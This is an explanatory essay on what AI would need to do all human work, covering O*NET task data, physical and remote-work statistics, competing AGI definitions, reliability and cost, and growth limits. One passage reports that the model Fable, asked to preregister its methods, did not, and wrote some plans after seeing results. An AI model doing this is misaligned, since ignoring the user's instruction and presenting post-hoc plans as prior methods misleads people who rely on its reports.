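# What AI would need to do the full range of human work, and how progress could be measured

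## Tasks, jobs and what counts as doing human work

Full automation of human work is a hypothetical state of the economy in which machines produce, without human labour, all the goods and services that people now produce. Some researchers think that AI, together with the robots it controls, could one day bring this about. The claim covers manual work, such as wiring a house, as well as office work, such as pricing that job in a spreadsheet, so testing it requires a way to describe what work consists of. Labour economists usually start by breaking jobs into tasks.

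Suppose an electrician goes to a house where half the sockets are dead. She asks the owner when the trouble began and what was running at the time, then takes readings along the circuit until she suspects a damaged cable behind the kitchen wall. She types an estimate into her phone, and the owner agrees to the price. She opens the wall, runs and connects a new cable, and tests the circuit. Later she files the certificate and sends the invoice. She remains responsible if the repair overheats months later.

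These parts of the job require very different things from a machine. The estimate and the invoice can be done entirely on a computer. The reasoning about the fault could happen anywhere, but diagnosis also requires something to hold the probes against the terminals. Pulling the cable requires hands that can work in a dark cavity whose contents nobody has mapped. Answering for the result is a legal and social responsibility more than an operation, and a person could still hold it even if a machine carried out every physical step perfectly.

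### How labour statistics describe work

A task is a unit of work with a result that someone can judge, such as fitting a socket or drafting a contract. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that employers or customers pay one kind of worker to do, and a job is one person's position within it. The most widely used catalogue of tasks and occupations is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. Its taxonomy has 1,016 occupational titles, and O*NET collects data on 923 of them. The current release, 31.0, came out in August 2026, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). Its *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries, or about twenty per occupation.

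Each task statement belongs to exactly one occupation. A task counts as "core" if at least 67 percent of respondents find it relevant to the occupation and its mean importance rating is 3.0 or higher; the rest are "supplemental". O*NET also connects occupations through a hierarchy of activities. It links the task statements to more than 2,000 detailed work activities, which it groups into 325 intermediate activities and then into 41 general ones, such as handling and moving objects. The hierarchy is useful for thinking about automation because a machine that learns one activity may affect many occupations.

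O*NET's *Electricians* lists 21 tasks with importance scores out of 100. Running conduit and pulling cable through concealed spaces scores 91, as does following blueprints. Keeping a licence current involves no wiring but scores 83, higher than testing circuits (78) or diagnosing faults (75). Preparing cost estimates and keeping business records both score 68. The profile also covers working conditions. Of the electricians who responded, 96 percent use their hands continually or almost continually, and 93 percent have face-to-face discussions every day.

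These lists have two limits. An importance score does not measure a share of working time, so adding up the scores of the tasks a machine can do does not give the share of the job that is automated. The statements also describe how people do the work, and a machine may do it differently. For example, an electrician uses a ladder to reach the ceiling, but a machine that wires ceilings may not need one.

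### Automating a task, a job or a sector

Full automation of a task, job or sector means that machines produce the output with no human labour. For a single task, such as sending an invoice, this is a fairly modest requirement. Automating a job requires machines to cover everything the job involves, which for a repairer includes talking with the owner and having some arrangement for who pays if the repair fails. A sector, such as construction or health care, contains many occupations, along with the work of passing things between them, which may not appear on any one occupation's list of tasks.

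The standard way to estimate how much AI will affect a job, as the economist Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, is to split the job into O*NET tasks and estimate the share that AI can do. Imas objects that this assumes the tasks are separable, so that automating one leaves the productivity of the others unchanged. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* accepts task-level analysis as the right place to start but argues that it is a mistake to treat the job as a checklist of items to cross out. Knowing that AI can do 60 percent of an occupation's tasks therefore isn't enough to determine whether the occupation needs fewer people, the same number or more.

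Counting can also mislead in the other direction, because machines sometimes take over a sector's output without copying the tasks people did. A washing machine cleans clothes without making the movements of a person at a washboard. If factories delivered walls with the cables already inside, much of the electrician's hardest task would disappear without a robot learning to do it.

### How much work is digital, and how much needs a body

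Digital work is work whose inputs and outputs all pass through a computer. Nobody collects official statistics on it under that name, and the nearest substitute is research on working at home. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, the economists Dingel and Neiman (2020) used O*NET surveys to sort nearly a thousand occupations. They ruled out any occupation that met at least one of fifteen conditions, such as working outdoors every day, wearing protective equipment most of the time, or rating "handling and moving objects" as very important. After matching the occupations with employment counts, they found that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home. Those jobs accounted for 46 percent of wages because they paid better than average. The share of jobs that could be done from home was 100 percent in computer and mathematical occupations and zero in construction.

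They call the 37 percent an upper bound because their conditions exclude only jobs that clearly can't be done from home. It includes 98 percent of teachers, and reclassifying teachers as unable to work from home would lower the total by about six percentage points. As a measure of digital work, the figure also leaves some out. Occupations that make up 14 percent of employment are excluded by a single condition, most often that they involve working directly with the public, and some of that contact could happen through a screen.

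More recent figures exist, but they measure practice:

- In 2025 employers made telework available to 14.7 percent of US workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey*, the official source on what jobs demand of the people in them.
- Axios' *Remote work continues to thrive* (2026) reports from another federal survey that 24 percent of workers did some or all of their work at home in 2019 and 34 percent in 2022, with little change since.
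- About a quarter of full workdays in the US took place at home or another remote location in 2025, a survey estimate that Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) cite in *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*.

None of these replaces the 37 percent, because a job that nobody does from home might still be possible to do from home. O*NET plans to add remote work to the working conditions it measures, which may provide better data.

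The Occupational Requirements Survey is the best source on physical work. Its 2025 estimates rest on about 50,600 observations of jobs at 12,900 establishments and represent 148.7 million workers. The estimates are still preliminary. In its *Occupational Requirements Survey Technical Note*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics advises against comparing one year with another. The table adds some 2024 figures from the Bureau's *Civilian workers* profile. "Low postures" means stooping, kneeling, crouching or crawling.

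| What the job involves | Share of US civilian workers | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Strength above the "sedentary" level | 69.7% | 2025 |
| Work in low postures | 56.1% | 2024 |
| "Medium" strength or more | 36.0% | 2025 |
| Some exposure to the outdoors | 35.2% | 2025 |
| Driving | 26.7% | 2024 |

The first row overstates how much work is physical. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Strength levels* factsheet counts a job as sedentary only if the worker lifts no more than ten pounds, does so only occasionally, and stands for at most a third of the day. Nearly all middle school teachers fall in the next category up, "light", largely because they stand. The use of hands distinguishes jobs even less well. In 2023 more than 99.5 percent of workers needed to grasp or hold things, but the Bureau includes holding a telephone receiver.

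The "medium" strength category, which covers jobs with occasional lifts of 26 to 50 pounds, gives a firmer lower figure. But it misses people such as dental assistants, who work with their fingers and are mostly in the "light" category. So somewhat over a third of US jobs involve real lifting, at most about a third could be done through a computer, and the rest mix the two or need a person in the room for some other reason. This division is rough because it combines two sources with different years and methods. Electricians, at least, are easy to place. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* profile, fewer than 0.5 percent of them telework routinely, more than 99.5 percent work in low postures, and on average they spend 88.7 percent of the day on their feet.

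A share of jobs is also not the same as a share of output. Dingel and Neiman explain in a column for CEPR, a network of economists, that jobs people can do at home and jobs they cannot may depend heavily on each other. The value of automating the digital work depends greatly on how far one kind of work can substitute for the other. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates in an essay that fully automating remote work would double the economy on its most conservative assumptions and multiply it more than tenfold on optimistic ones.

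### Possible, reliable, cheaper, used

People who disagree about whether a machine "can do" a task are often answering different questions. One is whether any machine has ever done it. A single good video of a robot fitting a socket would settle that, provided the robot was working by itself. Some demonstrations use teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. These show that the robot's body is adequate but provide little evidence about the AI. Success in the laboratory also doesn't establish transfer, which is the ability to succeed with objects, places or tasks that were not in the robot's training.

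Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed without human help. It has to be very high when a job combines many tasks. If a day's work has twenty tasks and a machine has an independent 95 percent chance of completing each one, it gets through the day without a failure about 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per task the figure is 82 percent, and at 99.9 percent it is 98 percent. In O*NET's survey, 76 percent of electricians rated being exact or highly accurate as extremely important in their job.

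How much reliability is enough depends on cost. Let *w* be what a person charges for the task, *m* the cost of one attempt by the machine, *k* the cost of checking the result, *p* the machine's reliability and *f* the cost of a failure, including the repair. Leaving aside the person's own mistakes, the machine is cheaper when

*m* + *k* + (1 − *p*) × *f* < *w*.

In an invented example, the electrician charges $40 to fit a socket, while the machine costs $10 and the check $5. If a failure costs $150 because somebody has to come back and redo the work, the machine is worth using once it is about 83 percent reliable. If a failure costs $10,000 on average because a few failures start fires, the machine has to be 99.75 percent reliable. A machine with the same test record could therefore be worth using in one setting but not in the other.

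Even if AI can do a job, employers may not use it. Remote work has spread unevenly even among occupations that suit it, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI to spread more evenly. Hansen and colleagues classified nearly 600 million job advertisements in five countries by whether they offered at least one remote day a week. Among US occupations that Dingel and Neiman had classed as suitable for home working, an average of 16 percent of advertisements in 2025 did so, with a range from almost none to 59 percent across occupations. Among the occupations classed as unsuitable, the average was 4 percent, but one reached 38 percent. Part of the mismatch with Dingel and Neiman's classification comes from the measure, since an employer may allow remote days without advertising them, and a job that nobody can do entirely from home may still allow one day a week. Even so, Hansen and colleagues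 find large differences between employers in the same industry hiring for the same occupations, and they conclude that remote work depends on how firms choose to design jobs as well as on what is technically feasible.

The answer to one of the four questions does not always settle the others. Firms use many unreliable machines with a person ready to step in, and some tasks that a machine could do cheaply stay with people because the law requires a licence. In O*NET's profile, 93 percent of electricians describe their job as "not at all automated", which answers only the question about use.

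### Why general AI came to mean office work

Passing a mathematics examination has tended to be easier for machines than pulling a cable through a wall, though most people would consider it the greater achievement. This pattern is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* traces it to 1988 and describes it as the observation that what is easy for humans is hard for machines, while what humans find difficult is often easier for computers. Computers did complex mathematics long before most robots could fold laundry or turn a doorknob. Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to become good at seeing and moving, so these feel effortless and we are barely aware of how we do them. Formal reasoning is recent, and we can write down many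 of its rules. The paradox describes the order in which engineers solved problems, but it is not a law, and we cannot use it to predict how long the gap will last.

Early descriptions of a generally intelligent machine included physical work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects (grasp, move, join and reshape them). AGI then came to mean the ability to do cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

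The briefing *AGI* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, is a typical case. It uses the term to mean AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complicated projects that last months. METR describes robots that could do virtually all physical tasks as a possible later result of AGI, especially if AI systems take over robotics research. A narrower definition is more practical because testing software is much easier than testing a robot in a thousand kitchens. But an AI system could meet that definition and still be unable to replace the cable behind the wall, and forecasting how soon it could do physical work requires separate evidence.

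## Definitions of general capability that can be tested

METR defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work at expert level, but there are many other definitions. The same machine can meet some of them and fail others, so a claim that AGI has arrived means little unless the speaker specifies which definition they are using. According to METR, Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, in a discussion of international security, for systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Testing a definition requires knowing which tasks count, how well the machine has to do them, whose performance it has to match and who decides. Most of the well-known definitions leave at least one of these unspecified.

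### Counting jobs

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In the passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, a program passes if it can do "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Nilsson measured progress toward passing by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably. His lecture slides list financial examiners and computer programmers alongside housekeeping cleaners and roofers' helpers, so the test includes manual work.

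Nilsson's fraction, however, could be a share of job titles, workers or wages. Suppose machines took over exactly the jobs that Dingel and Neiman found people could do from home. The score would be 37 percent if we counted US workers and 46 percent if we counted their wages. Someone, presumably whoever pays for the work, would also have to decide what "acceptably" means.

Geordie Rose, a founder of the robotics company Sanctuary AI, applied a similar idea to robots. He defines a general-purpose robot as one "physically capable of doing most of the world's work", from an accountant's to a zoologist's. This could be tested by counting the occupations in O*NET whose physical demands a robot can meet. But because the definition covers only physical capability, a robot could satisfy it before any AI is able to run the robot. Sanctuary AI's *The Case for General-Purpose Robots Over Special-Purpose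 Robots* claims that prototypes already do real work tasks "under pilot control", meaning that a person operates them remotely.

The best-known definition is in OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This wording does not exclude economically valuable physical work, such as plumbing. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) suggests that OpenAI did not have robots in mind, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. But the closure came three years after the charter, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, interprets the charter to mean that an AI qualifies if you would rather hire it than a person for almost any job. On that reading price matters too, although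 the charter's definition does not mention it.

Other definitions use economic results. METR's examples are $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10 percent. These are easy to check, but they depend on how much AI is used as well as on what it can do. Profits also depend on competition. If several companies sold equally capable systems, prices might fall so far that none of them earned $100 billion.

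### Measuring cognitive ability

Morris and colleagues, who wrote their framework at Google DeepMind, rate a system on two scales. Performance is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. For a general system the relevant tasks are non-physical ones. They include "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help. The levels of performance are:

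- **Emerging:** equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
- **Competent:** at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Expert:** at least the 90th percentile.
- **Exceptional:** at least the 99th percentile.
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone.

A general system is assigned a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, so a "Competent AGI" may be superhuman at some things and poor at a few others. From "Competent" upwards, systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill. An AI that writes English, for example, is compared with adults who are literate and fluent in English, not with a random sample of the world's population. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and similar systems as Emerging. They consider Competent AGI the best match for most earlier definitions, but they place the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels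 higher, at Exceptional.

They also argue that demonstrating that a system can do the work should be enough. If a definition required the system to have replaced workers, a capable system might fail to qualify only because the law or its owner's caution kept it out of use.

The framework's weak point is how it measures generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that Morris and colleagues treat a system as either narrow or general. A system that reaches the median on 60 percent of cognitive tasks and one that reaches it on 95 percent would both be Competent AGI, though they would have very different effects on an office. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality instead. There is also no agreed list of tasks for calculating such percentages. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that systems can't be classified unambiguously without a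 standard benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) still finds that existing benchmarks miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. That paper offers a taxonomy of cognitive abilities as a first step.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from human abilities instead of a list of tasks. To count as AGI, an AI has to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes its ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on test results, and which underlies most modern intelligence tests. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes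 up to ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

GPT-4 scored 27 on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from experience. An average partly hides a gap like that. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that in people an extreme deficiency in one area usually causes significant impairment overall, and it compares models under different methods of aggregation. The power mean shows why the method matters. If *a*₁ to *a*₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages, then

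AGI*ₚ* = ((*a*₁*ᵖ* + … + *a*₁₀*ᵖ*) / 10)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 still scores 57. With *p* = 0.5 it scores 49. As *p* approaches zero, so does its score, because other abilities can't make up for the missing one. The choice of *p* does not affect whether a system is AGI, since a system with perfect scores in every ability has a perfect average for any *p*, but it greatly affects how close a system appears to be.

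Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately omit motor skills, touch and the specialised know-how that employers pay for, and they do not offer their score as a direct predictor of automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates their definition highly for its tested measures and clear reference group. Employers would care whether a system may wait for a prompt at each step or has to act by itself, but the paper notes that Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify this.

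### Coffee and model cars

The coffee test requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee there. It has to identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in the cabinet. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak inspired the test when he predicted in *PC World* on 19 July 2007 that no robot would ever be able to do this. The post concludes only that "perhaps" we should credit a robot that managed it with general intelligence.

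The difficulty lies in the word "unfamiliar". A robot that has made a thousand cups in its manufacturer's laboratory has not shown that it can do so in other people's kitchens. But a company could conceivably build a robot that makes coffee in any kitchen and does nothing else. Morris and colleagues raise this problem about a similar set of tests by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of which is working as a competent cook in any kitchen. Failing such a test may show that a system is not AGI, but it is unclear whether passing would show that it is.

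Metaculus, a forecasting platform, combines several tests in each of two questions that people often cite as forecasts of AGI. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is the more demanding. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, gives the criteria, all of which a single unified system has to meet:

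- It passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to unmask it.
- Given suitable actuators and instructions written for people, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or an equivalent.
- It averages at least 90 percent on a set of questions from many fields of expertise.
- Its first answer is correct on at least 90 percent of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews.

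Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) does not require a robot. It opened seven months before the question that does, under the more ambitious title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Under that title, it required a system to pass an easier Turing test and score 90 percent on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The system also had to reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission test, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play. Metaculus forecasters have expected the system that can build the model car to come years after the weakly general one.

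Neither question measures reliability. One successful assembly of the car is enough, even if the previous nine attempts failed. A confident and credible statement by the developers can also settle either question without a public demonstration. Disputes go to a panel of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses.

### The definitions side by side

The table uses the Competent level to represent Google DeepMind's framework, and the original wording of the "weakly general" question.

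| Definition | Physical work included? | Threshold | Who judges | Cost counted? | Ability or actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test (2005) | Yes | Performs people's jobs acceptably; progress is the share of jobs | Not specified | No | Ability |
| General-purpose robot | Yes, but only the body | Physically capable of most of the world's work | Not specified | No | Ability |
| OpenAI charter (2018) | Not specified | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not specified | Not specified | Ability |
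| Competent AGI (2023) | No | 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Not specified; needs a standard benchmark | No | Ability |
| Ten cognitive abilities (2025) | No | Matches a well-educated adult on all ten | Anyone who runs the tests | No | Ability |
| Coffee test (2007) | Yes, one task | Makes coffee in an unfamiliar house | Not specified | No | Ability |
| First general AI system (2020) | Yes, one task | Passes four tests, including the model car | Developers' credible statement, or a panel of three | No | Ability |
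| Weakly general AI (2020) | No | Passes four tests, including SAT mathematics | Developers' credible statement, or a panel of three | No | Ability |

None of the eight definitions explicitly includes cost. A system could meet nearly all of them and still cost more than the people it was supposed to replace, in which case few employers would use it.

### One imagined system

Suppose a company announces a system that does nearly all office work as well as an expert. It prepares accounts, writes software, manages projects that last months and learns new procedures as a good employee would, but it cannot make coffee when connected to a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

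The system easily passes Google DeepMind's test. If "expert" means the 90th percentile of skilled adults, it is an Expert AGI, one level above Competent, because office work covers most cognitive tasks and the framework doesn't count physical ones. It also meets METR's definition. Because it is by definition not a robot, it fails the coffee test and is not a general-purpose robot in Rose's sense.

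The system gets a partial score on the employment test because it could replace the programmer and the financial examiner but not the roofer's helper. Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent is a rough estimate of the share of US jobs it could take, and this falls to about 31 percent if teachers are excluded because they don't really do office work. Nilsson would have called doing about a third of jobs progress toward human-level AI, but well short of a pass.

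Whether the system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter depends on what "most economically valuable work" covers. If it covers only work at a computer, the system passes, provided it outperforms people. If it covers all paid work, the answer depends on whether we count jobs or tasks. Jobs that people could do from home accounted for 46 percent of US wages, so the system would fall just short if we count jobs. But many other jobs include some office work, such as an electrician's estimates and invoices, and adding these tasks might bring the total above half.

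An AI system could do the work of an accounts department and still fall short of the cognitive definition proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues. They test underlying abilities because a system can sometimes complete a task by compensating for an ability it lacks. For example, the system might keep perfect written notes on every client but remember nothing without them. Employers might never notice, but its score for long-term memory storage would be low. It could also lose points for rhythm or musical judgment, which are part of the hearing tests but don't matter in accounts work.

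It is hard to tell whether the system would pass the tests in the Metaculus questions. Failing in an unfamiliar kitchen does not prove that it would fail to assemble the model car, since the parts come in a kit with instructions and the developers can choose the table, the lighting and the robot arms. If it cannot control a robot at all, it fails that test. It has more than enough mathematical ability for the "weakly general" question, but it may have trouble with the rules. A system that learned from a large part of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, and doing office work well does not show that it can learn an Atari game in 100 hours.

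### Has AGI already arrived?

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI already existed. They held that generality was its key property, and that the leading chatbots had it because they could handle a wide range of topics, tasks and languages. Morris and colleagues replied that a system also has to perform well, and that one that can do mathematics but is not reliably correct is not yet general enough to count as AGI.

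The same claim became common on X in 2026, this time about GPT-5.3 and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and Todd wrote his essay in response, arguing that it was wrong. He accepted that the models of the time were superhuman at reading and recalling text, and expert at coding tasks that take several hours. But he judged them worse than almost all people at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They also struggled with simple web navigation and could not retain what they learned for much longer than a week. Todd doubts those who argue that the models are already intelligent enough and lack only the software that turns them into agents. Even if they're right, he adds, nobody has AGI until someone builds that software.

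Later in the year, after models had improved, Ethan Mollick gave a more favorable verdict. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defined AGI as matching the majority of human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer", and noted that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. He called Fable "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

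Mollick's experiments show what the gaps looked like by then. From a single prompt, Fable worked out how to control a small keyboard that, as far as he knew, had no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. When asked to launch a business, it considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan. He stopped the experiment before Fable contacted anyone, so it did not show whether Fable could run the business.

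Fable also wrote an economics paper about company registration fees. The paper estimated that registrations rose by about 17 percent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17 percent when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. On a first reading, Mollick thought it was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had asked Fable to preregister its methods by publishing them before it saw the results. It did not, and it wrote some of its plans after earlier results had come in. On another project, it produced an accurate but joyless course website and did not identify the problem until he complained.

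This is useful evidence about the kinds of mistakes that remained, but weak evidence about how often they occur. One experienced user chose the tasks and judged most of the results, and no professionals did the same work for comparison. He also said that no human had fully checked the paper.

Little of the dispute between Todd and Mollick is about the definition. Both compare AI with skilled people on cognitive tasks, and most of the gap between their answers, "no" and "almost", could come from the months of progress between the models they discussed. If someone assembled a fair sample of computer tasks and had both professionals and Fable do them, the results might change both men's minds.

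Todd and people who already say "yes" disagree mostly about the definition. A system can be general in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's sense long before it matches the median professional on most tasks, so both sides could agree on every test result and still disagree about the label. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes this explicit by judging one strong claim of AGI against several families of definitions. Under the psychometric family, which includes the ten-ability definition, the systems tested in 2025 do not qualify, because the definition requires parity across the whole profile of abilities. That result applies to GPT-5 and its contemporaries, so it does not settle whether Fable qualifies.

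Todd has a practical reason for keeping the bar high. If people declare that AGI is here while daily life goes on much as before, others may conclude that AGI is nothing to prepare for. But one of his readers pointed out a problem with setting a high bar relative to human ability, which is that how much people can do varies by orders of magnitude depending on their tools and time. A mathematician with modern software can do far more than the same mathematician with a pencil, and most definitions do not specify which of them the machine has to beat.

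Some researchers would rather stop arguing about the label. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues against organising the field around it, and one account in the paper's collection of definitions calls for "a multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition". Todd also prefers to name specific capabilities. One is doing most economically important remote work for no more than a skilled person would cost. Another is doing most economically important tasks, including those that need robotic manipulation, more efficiently than people. These definitions include cost and robotics, which the popular ones mostly leave out. The second is closer to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL), the targets in surveys of AI researchers, which cover every task and every occupation.

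### Should physical work count?

Morris and colleagues grant that physical ability makes a system more general, but they do not consider it necessary for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and actuators. If a robot drops a cup, the cause may be poor planning or a worn gripper, and an engineer would struggle to tell which from a single score that combines the two. We also do not consider people less intelligent if an injury leaves them unable to use their hands.

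People who worry about AI research accelerating itself have a stronger reason to leave physical tasks out of the definition. Research on AI is largely computer work. Todd expects that an AI able to do almost everything people do could also do AI research, and he thinks systems that automate this research might arrive before systems that can do most other jobs. They could then speed up progress in everything else, possibly including robotics. Anyone who waited for a robot to make coffee might recognize the change years late.

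It is a poor choice for the claim that machines could do all human work, because it removes much of what has to be shown. Over a third of US jobs involve real lifting, and many of the rest need someone in the room. Sanctuary AI puts the requirement much higher, claiming that 98.6 percent of all work needs hand dexterity that makes it impossible for conventional robots to help. The company sells robots, and its figure should not be read as the share of work that needs skilled hands.

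The cognitive definitions may also separate mind from body too cleanly. Morris and colleagues allow that a system may need experience of the physical world to succeed at some cognitive tasks. *Physical AI* (2026) builds its definition of "Physical AGI" around this connection, describing a system that acts on what it knows and also acts to find things out. The electrician with the dead sockets does both. She cannot find the damaged cable by reasoning alone, so she takes readings and uses each one to decide where to put the probes next. A system that scored perfectly on written questions about wiring would have shown only part of that skill.

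Progress can still be measured when a definition includes physical work. *Physical AI* describes a system by its breadth, depth, plasticity and continuity, and treats generality as relative to a stated scope, standard and budget. It also rejects the idea that a general system has to work without any human help, so a machine could qualify as Physical AGI and still fall short of full automation. Wang and Sun's *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) adapts the five levels used for self-driving cars. Its lowest level covers robots that carry out isolated tasks. At the middle level, robots are versatile but unreliable when a task is entirely new, and at the highest they also understand human emotions and social situations. A robot electrician would need to be well above the middle level, because old houses often have things behind the walls that were not in the robot's training data.

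## Why automating most tasks is not automating the work

The effect of automating most of a job depends on how long the remaining tasks take and on how much everything else depends on them. If a robot electrician can handle nine out of ten old walls, the human labour needed to rewire a house could still be far from a tenth of what it was, and the output of an economy full of such machines could be far from ten times as large.

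### The hours that people still work

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if you automate 90 percent of a job, everyone does the other 10 percent. EIG quotes the remark in its essay on the last tenth of a job. For a single project we can work out what it implies. If rewiring a house takes 100 hours and people still have to work 10 of them, the job needs 10 hours of labour even if the machine does its part instantly. More generally, if a share *h* of the hours stays human and machines do the rest *s* times as fast as people did, then

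speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

However fast the machines become, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*h*. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share of hours that stays human | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Limit (1/*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
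| None | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |

The share of work automated should be measured in hours, but people often quote the share of cases. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which studies the automation of governance work in organisations, points out that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. They often will, since people keep the cases the machine couldn't handle. Suppose a firm rewires 90 ordinary houses at 20 hours each and 10 awkward ones at 80 hours each. A machine that handles all the ordinary houses has automated 90 percent of the cases, but the awkward ones account for 800 of the 2,600 hours. The machine can therefore reduce human hours by a factor of at most 3.25, not the 10 implied by the share of cases.

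Automating tasks can do even less to shorten calendar time. If the house has to stand open for a week until an inspector comes, a faster robot won't shorten that wait.

### Weak links

The 1/*h* limit assumes that every house needs the same amount of each kind of work. But in a whole economy, people can buy more of whatever has become cheap. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If the price of one thing rises by 1 percent relative to another, buyers use about σ percent less of it relative to the other. Left and right shoes have an elasticity near zero, while two brands of the same cable have a very high one.

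Economists usually put this into a constant-elasticity production function. For two tasks of equal weight it is

*Y* = (½ *X*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ *X*₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the amounts of each task and *Y* is output. Let the first task be design and paperwork, the second installation, and let both start at 1, so that output is also 1. AI now multiplies the design work by 100 and leaves installation alone. If σ is 0.5, output rises to 1.98, and even infinite design work would only bring it to 2. If σ is 2, output rises to about 30 and has no ceiling. In the first case installation is a weak link, a task that limits the output of the whole because the other tasks cannot make up for it.

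Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this function to an entire economy with an elasticity below one. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so the automated share approaches 100 percent. Yet growth stays steady, and workers keep receiving about two thirds of GDP. This happens because of Baumol's cost disease: as automated goods become cheaper, people don't buy enough more of them to offset the lower prices, so spending shifts to things that still need labour.

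They also work out when growth would explode, meaning accelerate without bound. If the elasticity is below one, machines have to take over every task. If it is exactly one, they only have to take over a large enough share, which can be half of the tasks in one example. If it is above one, growth can explode without any automation, because labour is no longer essential and capital can replace it. That hasn't happened, which is one reason to think the elasticity is below one.

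Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to quantify this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They find that if machines became infinitely productive at work that now accounts for a share *s* of the economy, with everything else unchanged, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table applies this formula to three of their cases: software, which is about 2 percent of US GDP; cognitive labour, which they put at a third; and an economy in which only 5 percent of tasks cannot be automated.

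| Elasticity σ | Software (2%) | Cognitive labour (a third) | 95% of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

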